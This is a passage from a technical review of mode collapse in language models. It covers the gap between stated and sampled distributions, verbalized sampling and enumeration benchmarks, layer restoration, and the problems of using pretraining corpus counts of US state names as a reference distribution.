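Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine this gap by giving a model a target distribution. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on biased coins. The model was good at judging whether a set of flips matched a given bias, but when asked to produce 100 flips at each bias, it did not reproduce the biases accurately.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a more drastic version in GPT-4o. They told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. When they asked it in one call to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

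Jang and colleagues measured the errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares and runs from 0 to 1. Over five tasks, eight prompts that asked for one answer per call had average distances between 0.43 and 0.52, including prompts that warned about bias or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Two prompts that asked for the whole distribution, one as probabilities and the other as a list of examples with repeats, each had a distance of 0.03. This confirms that a list can show unequal shares when the prompt allows repeats.

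Unlucky draws do not explain the mismatch. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, read the probabilities directly from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. They also corrected their distances for sample size by subtracting the error that a perfect sampler would make with the same number of draws. The median distance was still 0.37 to 0.82 across five families of distributions, although the model named the family and its parameters correctly for at least 90% of the targets.

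These experiments are only partly relevant to "Name a US state" because their prompts supply the target, so a model told "70% A" can state the distribution by copying it. Opinion surveys are a closer parallel, since the prompt doesn't contain the answer shares. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 survey questions with those of real respondents. The average distance from the human shares was 0.46 when the model answered as one simulated person at a time, and 0.22 when it stated the whole distribution in one call. The stated and sampled distributions therefore differed by at least 0.24 on average.

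Models often reproduce a distribution more accurately by stating it than through repeated sampling, but not always. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with human behavioural data, found that most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated it. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to come closer when sampled. Centaur-70B, for example, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones.

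In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), probabilities estimated from repeated replies matched actual accuracy better than stated probabilities for one general-purpose model, GPT-4.1-mini, but worse for another, GPT-5.4-nano. These probabilities express a model's confidence in a choice of action, so they have a correct value, unlike a preference among states. The results show that stated probabilities are not a reliable substitute for sampling, and the relation between the two needs checking for each model.

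Instruction tuning seems to widen the gap. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five small sampling tasks. The average distance from the target rose from about 0.20 to between 0.34 and 0.54. OLMo 2's developers released the model from every stage of training, and the distance rose at each stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 at the end. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code, but no instruction tuning, did slightly better than its base model, so additional training does not by itself increase the distance.

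Training can also narrow the gap. Arabi and colleagues rewarded their small model for outcomes it had produced too rarely and penalised those it had produced too often. The probability of heads for the 0.5% coin fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still eight times too high. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports substantial improvements from fine-tuning in 12 models, including on types of distribution absent from the training data.

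### Deciding which replies are the same answer

Every measure so far requires sorting the replies into answers. This is fairly easy for the US states, although "CA" has to count as California. A program that searches for names inside longer replies also must not find Kansas in "Arkansas" or Virginia in "West Virginia". Other closed lists are harder to sort, and sorting errors can change the result.

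*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) prints eight replies from Llama 3.1 8B to a request for a US national park. Four are "Yellowstone" and four are "Yellowstone National Park". Exact string matching counts these as two equally common answers, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, although they name the same park and the entropy should be zero. If the answer key contains only the longer name, exact matching also marks the four shorter replies wrong, and precision falls from 100% to 50%. The prompt asked for the answer without explanation or punctuation, which removes stray words but doesn't specify which form of the name to use.

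Such gaps are a problem in CoverageQA, the question set that the 40-question benchmark extends. Zhang, Wang and Soh noticed that its answer keys can omit aliases and near-equivalent names, so they gave each reply to a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the question and the list of correct answers. The judge had to match the reply to a listed answer with the same meaning, or return "None" if there wasn't one. Each "None" lowered precision.

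A judge can recognise aliases, but it can also make mistakes. Merging two different answers makes the model look more collapsed than it is, while counting two names for one answer separately makes it look more varied. The judge also can't make up for correct answers missing from the key. A model that names a valid park missing from the list would still get "None", and would lose precision for an unusual answer that a diversity test should reward.

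Liu and colleagues use exact matching for questions with fixed answer sets. For open-ended questions, they use a trained classifier to decide whether two replies mean the same thing. The classifier agreed with human labels 79% of the time on one test set and 88% on another. When the answer set is fixed, researchers can often avoid such errors by checking the matches by hand, because a hundred short replies usually contain few different strings.

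Researchers also need a rule for counting wrong answers. Zhang, Wang and Soh calculate entropy over the correct answers only, so a model that gives 60 varied correct answers and 40 wrong ones gets the same entropy as a model that gives the 60 alone. The two models differ only in their precision scores. Arabi and colleagues instead put all invalid replies into one extra category with a target probability of zero, so every wrong answer increases the distance from the target. With KL(P||Q), adding such a category to both distributions has a similar effect, because wrong answers take probability away from the correct ones. If 40% of the replies are wrong and the rest match the reference exactly, the divergence is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. The divergence would be zero if the wrong answers were dropped and the rest rescaled.

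## What enumeration experiments have found

Much of the evidence on closed answer sets comes from CoverageQA, a question set Wong and colleagues published in 2024, and from a benchmark other researchers later built on it. Wong and colleagues used an equal distribution over each question's correct answers as their standard, and measured Llama 3's KL divergence from it. For commercial models, they counted how many of the correct answers appeared at least once. The models they tested are more than two years old, but researchers still use the questions.

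### Forty questions and eight models

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues took 10 questions from CoverageQA and wrote 30 more in the same style. Every question has at least 20 correct answers, and each prompting method produced 100 answers per question, with 20 per call in the list formats. Wong and colleagues had compared a model's answers with a uniform distribution over the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues instead used KL divergence to compare them with the frequencies of those answers in RedPajama, a large corpus of web text. A model that gave every correct answer equally often would therefore usually score above zero.

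The published results cover eight models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, and Qwen3-235B from Alibaba. All of them came out in 2025, and their developers have released newer models since. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Prompting method | KL divergence from corpus | Coverage | Precision |
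|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14.43 ± 3.87 | 0.10 ± 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Direct, with step-by-step reasoning first | 14.33 ± 3.90 | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Multi-turn | 5.38 ± 4.24 | 0.51 ± 0.25 | 0.96 |
| List | 4.27 ± 3.88 | 0.64 ± 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Verbalized sampling, standard | 3.50 ± 3.05 | 0.67 ± 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Verbalized sampling, with reasoning first | 3.23 ± 2.86 | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Verbalized sampling, multi-turn | 3.22 ± 3.02 | 0.71 ± 0.21 | 0.96 |

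With direct prompting, a hundred replies contained on average only a tenth of the correct answers, or two for a question with 20. Asking the model to reason before answering did not help. The KL values for direct prompting are so large mainly because most correct answers never appear in the sample.

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a plain list. Going from direct prompting to a list lowers the KL divergence by 10.16, and adding probabilities lowers it by a further 0.77. The list therefore accounts for about 93% of the reduction in KL divergence that standard verbalized sampling achieves, and about 95% of the gain in coverage. Part of the list's coverage comes from the format itself, which guarantees a minimum of about 0.65 for a question with 31 correct answers.

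The drop in precision means that about four answers in a hundred were wrong when the model gave several answers in one call or one conversation. A model asked for 20 answers may run out of ones it knows, whereas direct prompting asks for only one at a time. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the smaller models, had the lowest precision with plain lists, at 0.93.

The figures after the ± sign appear to be standard deviations across questions, and they are large. For lists, the spread in KL divergence (3.88) is nearly as big as the average (4.27), so the average is a poor guide to how a model will do on any particular question. With 40 questions, a standard deviation of 0.22 in coverage gives a standard error of about 0.035, slightly more than the 0.03 gap between lists and verbalized sampling. The comparison is more precise than this suggests, because every method was tested on the same questions. Zhang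 and colleagues report that standard verbalized sampling significantly improved both KL divergence and coverage. They used one-tailed t-tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction as evidence.

The averages also hide differences between the models. This table gives the coverage for each one:

| Model | Direct | Multi-turn | List | Verbalized sampling, standard | Verbalized sampling, multi-turn |
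|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| o3 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

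Direct prompting gave low coverage for all eight models, including o3 and DeepSeek R1, which generate a long chain of reasoning before answering. Adding probabilities to a list changed coverage by between −0.01 and +0.06, depending on the model. It lowered the KL divergence for every model, by between 0.04 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 1.37 (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest coverage of the eight models under direct prompting and the highest under multi-turn verbalized sampling, so a ranking of models by diversity would depend heavily on the prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet also accounts for more than half of the multi-turn form's average advantage over standard verbalized sampling. For the other seven models, the average advantage is only about 0.02.

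### Whether the stated probabilities help

Multi-turn verbalized sampling differs from a plain list in that the model outputs probabilities and has its earlier batches of answers in context when it generates the next one. Zhang and colleagues did not test a plain list continued over several turns, so the benchmark results don't establish how much of the multi-turn form's higher coverage comes from the probabilities. Having the earlier batches in context may be enough to reduce repeats.

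Liu and colleagues (April 2026) compared lists with and without probabilities on a different set of 23 questions, which ask for items such as the days of the week. A single correct answer covers 6.1% of the answer key on average, so a typical key has about 16 answers, fewer than in the 40-question benchmark. They tested two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, and put the request for all the answers either in the question itself or in the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. The system prompt version is closer to the original wording of verbalized sampling.

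The table shows the coverage after 50 answers:

| Where the request appeared | Llama 3.1 8B, plain list | Llama 3.1 8B, with probabilities | GPT-4o, plain list | GPT-4o, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the question | 88.6% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| In the system prompt | 72.0% | 79.2% | 68.1% | 68.6% |

Adding probabilities raised coverage in three of the four comparisons and lowered it in the other. Putting the request in the question made a larger difference. For plain lists, it raised coverage by 17 percentage points for Llama and 22 for GPT-4o. When Liu and colleagues continued to 1,000 answers, coverage reached 91% to 98% in every condition, so the prompts mostly affected how quickly the answers appeared.

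These results are consistent with the lower KL divergence in the 40-question benchmark, because coverage ignores how often each answer appears. But they weaken the case that the probabilities are the main source of variety. For a short list of possible answers, a clearly worded request for all of them produced about as many different answers as verbalized sampling, and sometimes more.

### Rolling a die

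People can disagree about how often a model should name California, but a fair die has a known distribution. Zhang and colleagues asked models to simulate rolls of a six-sided die and collected 600 rolls per method, with five rolls per call for the list formats. They then compared the results with equal shares. The average KL divergences were:

| Prompting method | KL divergence from equal shares |
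|---|---|
| Direct | 0.926 |
| Direct, with step-by-step reasoning first | 1.163 |
| Multi-turn | 0.119 |
| List | 0.058 |
| Verbalized sampling, standard | 0.027 |
| Verbalized sampling, with reasoning first | 0.038 |
| Verbalized sampling, multi-turn | 0.029 |

Under direct prompting, Gemini 2.5 Pro concentrated its die rolls on 4. Reasoning first made the average worse, even though a model that reasons could notice that all six numbers should be equally likely.

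These differences are easier to judge when converted to an effective number of faces, based on entropy. If the divergence is KL(Q||P) in nats, where Q is the distribution of rolls and P is the fair die, this number is 6 × e^(−KL). The average divergence corresponds to about 2.4 faces for direct prompting, 5.7 for lists and 5.8 for standard verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling has less than half the KL divergence of the plain list, but both are close to six faces. Both also diverge more than chance would produce, since 600 independent rolls of a fair die have an expected divergence of about 0.004.

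A low divergence on this test also doesn't show that the rolls were random. A model could write five different numbers in every list and vary which number it left out. Its totals would then be almost equal, even though five rolls of a fair die are all different only about 9% of the time. The KL divergence depends only on the totals, so it would not reveal the pattern. Such lists would be unsuitable for simulating a game of chance, though they would work for someone who needs an equal number of each face.

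### How narrow the default is

Kirsten and colleagues (September 2026) measured default diversity in ten models with requests such as a short story about a well-known chemist. The models they name include GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, which date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not necessarily describe the newest systems at the time of the study. Averaged over the prompts, the models gave between 1.9 and 4 different valid names in ten ordinary replies. For comparison, ten independent draws from fifty equally likely answers would include about nine different ones.

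They then tried three ways of getting more names from the same budget of ten responses: excluding earlier names, as in their measure of latent diversity; asking for alternatives in follow-up turns; and asking for several names at once. Every method produced more valid names than ordinary sampling for every model. Across all the prompts together, the median gain was 51 names when asking for several at once, and 83 and 85 for the other two methods.

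That ordering differs from the one in the 40-question benchmark, where asking for a list in one call gave higher coverage than asking for another answer in each turn. The studies used different models and kinds of answer. A story or an article about each person is much longer than a state's name, and ten of them may be harder to produce in one reply. The advantage of a list over a conversation may therefore not extend beyond short answers.

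Even pooled, the ten models named only 2% to 24% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia lists, depending on the profession. This is weaker evidence of mode collapse than a missing US state, because the prompt asks for someone well known. The models also differed in whom they favoured, so users of different models may get different standard examples.

### Choosing between options in the prompt

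A model does not have to recall the valid answers if the prompt contains them all. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses such prompts to compare base models with aligned ones. In one set of problems, the prompt gives the number of marbles of each of two colours in a bag, and the model completes a sentence by naming the colour of a marble drawn at random. The probability of each colour should match its share of the marbles.

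The researchers tested eight open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They read each model's probabilities for the next word instead of sampling replies, and added together the probabilities for different spellings of the same option, such as "red" and "Red".

With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, the probability of red should be 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Measured by entropy, the effective number of answers is very close to 2 for the correct distribution and about 1.02 for GPT-4o's.

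Instruction tuning also had an advantage. On the marble problems, it raised the combined probability of the two colours for all eight models, from a range of 0.30 to 0.54 in the base models to 0.54 to 1.00 in the tuned versions. This combined probability plays the same role as precision, although the comparison is a little unfair to base models, which may put the rest of their probability on other grammatical ways to continue the sentence. On problems that asked for a whole number from a stated range, the base models already gave valid answers a probability of 0.82 to 0.96, and tuning lowered that figure slightly for two of the eight models.

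Lovering and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models better at choosing a valid option but reduces the entropy of their choices too much. Only the tuned models were instructed to match the numbers in the prompt, so the test conditions differed from those for the untuned models. That instruction should have made the tuned models' choices more proportionate, so it is more striking that they were so concentrated.

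Which option a model favoured often had little to do with the numbers. GPT-4o mini tended to choose the option that came first in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B the one that came second. The choice of words and their frequency also mattered. A model can therefore give mostly one answer without having a stable preference for it, and just reversing the order of two options may change which one it favours.

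### Restoring parts of the base model

If an aligned model still has the knowledge needed to give varied answers, it might be possible to make its default replies more varied without retraining it or changing the prompt. Zhang, Wang and Soh (February 2026) tested a way to do this, which they call selective layer restoration. A language model is a stack of layers, each processing the output of the one before. They replaced a continuous run of layers in an aligned model with the corresponding layers of its base model. The resulting hybrid is the same size as the original.

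To choose the layers, they used 40 prompts asking for a random digit or letter within a stated range, such as a whole number from 0 to 5. Every valid answer is a single token, so they could read its probability directly. For each possible run of layers, they calculated the total probability the hybrid gave to valid answers and the entropy among those answers. They chose the run with the highest entropy that kept the average probability of a valid answer at 90% or more of the aligned model's level. They restored 6 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Qwen2.5 7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B.

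In these simple tasks, for each of the three aligned models, some hybrid was at least as good on both validity and variety and better on one of them. The aligned models' outputs were therefore more concentrated than following the instruction required.

Zhang, Wang and Soh then gave the hybrids the 40 questions from the benchmark, and collected 128 separate replies to each at a temperature of 1. The effective numbers in this table are calculated from the average entropies:

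| Model | Precision | Entropy (nats) | Effective number, from entropy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 0.99 | 1.44 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, restored | 0.97 | 2.32 | 10.2 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, aligned | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, restored | 0.98 | 1.58 | 4.9 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B, aligned | 0.99 | 0.77 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B, restored | 0.98 | 1.83 | 6.2 | 0.31 |

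Coverage more than doubled for all three models, and precision fell by about two percentage points. Because every reply came from a separate call, the increase cannot be due to the list format.

The position of the restored layers mattered. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the stack made almost no difference. Restoring them at the end raised entropy, but precision fell to 0.70 for Qwen. Averaging all the weights of the base and aligned models gave smaller gains than restoring the chosen layers. These comparisons show that restoring an arbitrary part of the base model is not enough, but they don't prove that alignment caused the concentration in the chosen layers, because changing one layer alters the input to every later layer.

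The sampling method limits how far these figures can be compared with others. Zhang, Wang and Soh used min-p sampling with a setting of 0.1, which removes every token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token. If a model gave "California" a probability of 0.87, it could not produce any state whose first token had a probability below 0.087, so at most one other state could appear. The aligned models' coverage might have been higher without this filter.

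The filter may also explain why a higher temperature did less harm than Wong and colleagues had found. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased the aligned Llama model's coverage from 0.20 to 0.33, while precision stayed at 0.98. Coverage rose by only 0.04 for the aligned Qwen model and 0.07 for the aligned Gemma model. Combining the higher temperature with restored layers raised coverage to 0.62 for Llama, 0.41 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma. Kirsten and colleagues found that extra randomness alone did little to widen the range of names in their tests, so the benefit of a higher temperature seems to depend on the model, the question and the filter.

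The same study also tested verbalized sampling, with four answers per call. The aligned models' coverage was 0.37 for Llama, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.19 for Gemma, much lower than the average of 0.67 in the original benchmark. These models are smaller than most of the original eight, and the original prompts asked for 20 answers per call, so either difference could explain the lower coverage. For Llama and Gemma, restoring layers and asking for one answer at a time gave higher coverage than verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling on the restored models gave higher coverage than either method alone, at 0.64 for Llama, 0.32 for Qwen and 0.36 for Gemma.

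### Which models cover the most answers

Liu and colleagues asked 18 open models for complete lists. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from 2024, reached 96.9% coverage. Splitting the 50 answers between the two best models raised coverage only to 97.1%, and picking the best model for each question in hindsight raised it to 97.9%. No model beat all the others by as much as 5% on any question. Only the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was clearly weaker.

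All 18 models came out in 2024 or 2025. Liu and colleagues also tested three 2026 models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only on open-ended requests, where nobody can list all the valid answers. When asked for as many answers as possible, these models gave an average of 27.0, 24.2 and 23.7 different answers out of the 50 collected per request. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, gave 28.1, and OLMo 2 1B, a very small open model, gave 42.6. The newer models' answers received higher quality ratings than those of either older model, so the number of different answers alone does not show which model is most useful. These results do not measure how often the 2026 models would answer "California", but they give no sign that newer models repeat themselves less.

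## Word counts in a pretraining corpus as the reference

Researchers who want to compute a KL divergence for answers to "Name a US state" must choose the reference distribution P themselves, because the question doesn't specify how often a model should answer "Ohio". Zhang and colleagues used the frequencies of the state names in a large collection of web text. A base model learns from similar text, so they treat these frequencies as an approximation of what the model learned before alignment narrowed its replies. Their claim that verbalized sampling can restore this earlier distribution is based largely on one experiment with the fifty states.

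### The US-state experiment

The corpus was RedPajama, an open collection of about 900 million English web documents. Zhang and colleagues searched it for state names and converted the counts into shares of the total.

They then put the question to GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet in three formats. For direct prompting, they collected 500 separate replies, to match the number of answers in ten lists of fifty states. For list prompting, they asked for all possible answers in each of ten trials and averaged the resulting shares. For verbalized sampling, they asked for "all possible responses, each paired with its corresponding probability relative to the full distribution", and averaged each state's stated probability over ten trials.

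They compared each of the three distributions with the corpus shares and with equal shares for all states:

| Reference | Model | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus shares | GPT-4.1 | 14.886 | 0.438 | 0.132 |
| Corpus shares | Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.160 | 0.438 | 0.122 |
| Equal shares | GPT-4.1 | 0.514 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| Equal shares | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.892 | 0.000 | 0.412 |

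Verbalized sampling has the lowest divergence from the corpus for both models. Direct prompting has very large divergences because some states are missing from its answers, as in the 40-question benchmark. The lists give every state the same share, so their divergence from a uniform distribution is zero, and both models have the same divergence from the corpus.

The values for direct prompting in the equal-shares rows look surprisingly small for a model that answers "California" 95% of the time. Claude's direct replies have an entropy of 0.207 nats, so their divergence from equal shares over fifty states, KL(Q||P), is ln 50 − 0.207, or 3.71. The published value of 0.892 equals ln 3 − 0.207, so it seems to be the divergence from equal shares of only the three states Claude named. The figures for lists and verbalized sampling cover all fifty. Measured over all fifty states, Claude's divergence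 is 3.71 with direct prompting and 0.41 with verbalized sampling, a much wider gap than in the table.

The list column also shows how uneven the corpus is. Values as large as 16 can only come from the order KL(P||Q), because the reverse order gives no weight to states that the model never names. When Q gives every state an equal share, KL(P||Q) is ln 50 minus the entropy of P. A value of 0.438 therefore means that the corpus shares have an entropy of 3.47 nats, the same as about 32 equally likely states. The same calculation gives about 33 states for Claude's stated probabilities and 35 for GPT-4.1's, so both distributions are only slightly more even than the corpus.

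A divergence of 0.12 is small compared with 16, but it is still compatible with large errors. Suppose a model overstated the shares of some states by 47% and understated the rest by 47%, with each group making up half of all mentions in the corpus. The divergence would be −½ ln 1.47 − ½ ln 0.53, or about 0.12. The published figure could therefore come from a table that is wrong by nearly half for every state, or from one that is nearly right for most states and badly wrong for a few.

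Averaging over ten trials makes the match look closer than it would to someone who prompts the model once and gets a single table. Suppose two answers are equally common, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in one reply and 0.2 and 0.8 in the next. Each table has a divergence of 0.22 from the truth, but their average is exactly right. In general, the divergence of an average table from P is never larger than the average divergence of the separate tables.

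An earlier version of the experiment gives some idea of how much the tables vary. In a submission to another conference, Zhang and colleagues used 50 answers per format instead of 500. The stated probabilities diverged from the corpus by 0.139 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for Claude 4 Sonnet, not much more than in the later version. Claude's divergence from equal shares changed more, from 0.232 to 0.412. Averaging cannot have caused this increase, because an average table's divergence from equal shares is never greater than the average divergence of the tables that go into it. Claude must therefore have stated more uneven probabilities in the later run.

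Zhang and colleagues call the corpus shares the "ground-truth" distribution for ease of reading, but they say the shares are a proxy. They also call the experiment a proof of concept on a simple task and plan to extend it to more complex subjects. The Decoder's news article about the method, *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique*, reported that the answers "closely mirrored the original training data". The experiment cannot establish that, partly because of what a word count measures.

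### A mention is not an answer

The sentence "The Ohio River flooded the town" adds one to Ohio's count, although nobody in it has asked for a state or named one. Mentions of California include wine labels, court cases, university names and song lyrics. The corpus share of a state averages over every context in which its name can occur, weighted by how common each context is:

P(a) = Σ Pr(c) · Pr(a | c)

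Here the sum runs over contexts c in which the text names a state, and Pr(c) is the share of all mentions that occur in context c. A base model's probability of answering "Ohio" to "Name a US state" applies to one such context, a request for an example. These requests make up a tiny part of web text, so they hardly affect the average, and people's answers to them could be distributed quite differently from mentions in general.

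New York has the highest count of any state name in the corpus, probably in large part because the name also refers to the city. Claude 4 Sonnet's direct replies do not reflect this top position. Many state names have other common meanings. Washington is also the national capital and the first president, Georgia is a country, and Delaware and Mississippi are rivers. In the chart that Zhang and colleagues order by corpus share, the first five states are New York, California, Washington, Texas and Florida. Washington ranked only thirteenth by population in the 2020 census. Population is not the only reason people write about a state, but mentions of the capital are the obvious explanation for Washington's high position.

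State names that appear inside other names can distort corpus counts as well as the sorting of replies. If a search for "Virginia" also counts West Virginia, 90 mentions of Virginia and 30 of West Virginia become 120 and 30, which raises the ratio between them from 3 to 4. "Arkansas" adds to the count for Kansas only if the search ignores capital letters and word boundaries. Kansas City also adds to it, though the larger of the two cities with that name is in Missouri. In a fuller chart of the states, apparently in corpus order, Virginia ranks sixth and Kansas eighteenth, compared with twelfth and thirty-fifth by population.

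A program could avoid part of this problem by searching for whole words, matching the longest name first so that "West Virginia" does not count for Virginia, and applying a set rule to "Calif." and "CA". Zhang and colleagues write only that they searched the data for the state names and calculated their frequency. Without a stated matching rule, readers can't tell how much of Virginia's share comes from mentions of West Virginia, and another researcher might get a different reference from the same corpus.

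Such errors are large enough to matter at the scale of the reported divergences. As an invented example, suppose Washington has 6% of the mentions and the model states 3% because it takes the question to be about the state. That one entry contributes 0.06 × ln 2, or about 0.04 nats, a third of Claude's 0.122. The model would score worse for reading the question correctly than if it had confused the state with the capital and stated 6%. Readers could tell which of these happened from a published list of the fifty stated probabilities beside the fifty corpus shares, but not from a single KL value.

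Counting phrases such as "the state of Georgia" or "states such as Ohio" instead of bare names would remove some of the ambiguity, because these phrases rarely refer to anything else. But writers use "the state of Washington" or "New York State" when the bare name might mislead, and they have less need to write "the state of Ohio", so counts of such phrases would be biased toward states with ambiguous names. The phrase "states such as" is closer to the task because it introduces examples, but writers choose examples to fit their topic, such as Florida in an article on hurricanes.

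### Whose training data the counts describe

Even perfect counts would describe only RedPajama, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training data for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues justify using RedPajama by noting that earlier work used it as pretraining data. That makes it a reasonable example of the text models learn from, but it doesn't show that these two models' training data has similar counts.

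The order of Texas and Vermont by number of mentions is probably the same across large collections of web text, but finer details vary more. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) listed the most common n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in several open corpora. "Of the" and "in the" were among the most common two-word runs in every corpus, while the lists of three-word runs differed more. Two of the corpora, OSCAR and The Pile, have many frequent runs that look like leftover web-page code.

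Leftovers of this kind could affect the state counts directly. Many order forms contain a menu of all fifty states, and each copy in a corpus adds one mention of every state, which pulls their shares towards equality. If menus supplied a fifth of all state mentions, a state with 0.2% of the other mentions would have 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2%, or 0.56%, of the total, nearly three times its share without the menus. Whether a corpus keeps the menus depends on how its makers cleaned the pages and removed duplicates.

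Developers also do not feed a corpus to a model exactly as it stands. They mix sources in chosen proportions and may pass over some of them several times. The number of times a model meets a name in training is therefore a weighted sum:

n(a) = Σ w(s) · c(a, s)

where c(a, s) is the number of mentions of a in source s, and w(s) is the number of passes over that source. Suppose a set of web pages mentions California 900 times and Ohio 100 times, while an encyclopedia mentions them 60 and 40 times. One pass over everything gives California 87% of the mentions. Five passes over the encyclopedia reduce its share to 80%, although no document has changed.

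Researchers who relate counts to a model's behaviour often handle such details carefully. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) counts n-grams only after cutting the training text into the pieces that the model would receive. If a cut fell between "New" and "York", the pair did not count, because the model never received the two words together. The paper uses totals for the whole training set even when it studies a model partway through training, and treats the difference as immaterial for its purpose. A few lost pairs would hardly matter for a rough ranking of fifty states either. Unknown source weights are a more serious problem, because they could change the shares of many states at once.

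Zhang and colleagues first presented the state experiment as a way to probe the hidden training data of commercial models. Outsiders could use such a method to look for biases in that data. But GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet come from different companies, and their stated probabilities match RedPajama about equally well. Either the two training sets have nearly the same distribution of state names, or the stated probabilities reflect something more general than either set. Either way, the match reveals little about what is particular to one company's data. A probe of hidden data needs a question whose answers appear at different rates in different plausible corpora.

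### What a close match could mean

Zhang and colleagues write that their method "helps unlock pre-trained generative diversity". On this reading, the aligned model still contains its base model's answer distribution, and asking for probabilities brings it out. If that is true, one would expect the close match with the corpus.

The same match could arise simply because the model learned from its training text which states are more prominent. It can learn that California is more prominent than Wyoming, just as it can learn which of two cities is larger. When prompted for a probability beside each state, it could then output higher numbers for the more prominent ones. The numbers would reflect what the model had learned about the world, or about text, and it could produce them even if its base version had answered "Name a US state" with "Alabama" half the time because many lists begin with it.

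Population is one obvious source for such an estimate. The 2020 census counts for the fifty states have an entropy of 3.46 nats, which gives a divergence of 0.45 from equal shares, compared with 0.438 for the corpus. Population and corpus mentions are almost equally uneven, each with an effective number of about 32 states. California, Texas and Florida, the three most populous states, are also among the five most mentioned after New York. A model that wrote down approximate population shares might therefore score quite well against the corpus. Zhang and colleagues compare the stated probabilities only with the corpus and with equal shares, so their results do not rule out this explanation.

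If verbalized sampling recovers the base model's distribution, it should also work for jokes or stories, but if it draws on the model's knowledge of how prominent each state is, the result may not carry over, because the model has no similar facts about how common each possible joke is. Across Zhang and colleagues' separate creative-writing experiments with Tulu 3, verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Two sets of poems can be equally varied without resembling each other, though, so this figure doesn't show that the aligned model returned to the poems its base version would have written.

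Other closed lists, such as the months of the year, could help to separate word frequency from knowledge of the subject, even for commercial models. "May" is also a very common verb, so a count that ignores capital letters would put it far ahead of every other month. A model whose stated probabilities for "Name a month" followed this count would give May most of the total. If the model gave May an ordinary share, its probabilities would have to reflect something closer to the meaning of the question than word frequency. The match for the states would then be good partly because the counts of state names happen to track the states' prominence.

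### A test with an open model

To tell whether a model is recovering the pretraining distribution or using its knowledge of which states are prominent, researchers need a model whose training text, base version and aligned version are all public. The OLMo family meets these conditions because its developers release both the models and the data. Tulu 3 meets only some of them because it starts from a Llama base model whose training data Meta has not published.

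Tools for counting words in a pretraining corpus already exist. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts word sequences (n-grams) of any length in a corpus of a trillion tokens. *The COUNT* (2026) provides tables of n-gram counts for all of Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of the OLMo 3 models, and the code that built them. A researcher could look up "Ohio", "state of Ohio" and "states such as Ohio" without processing the text again, as long as the tables cover phrases of that length. The researcher would still have to account for the proportions in which the developers mixed the data sources.

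*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) shows how to relate such counts to a model's predictions. The researchers counted words in each model's training data, which was The Pile for the Pythia models and OpenWebText for several others. They counted whole words rather than tokens because the models split words differently. They computed the correlation between each model's log-probability for a word and the word's log-probability based on the counts alone.

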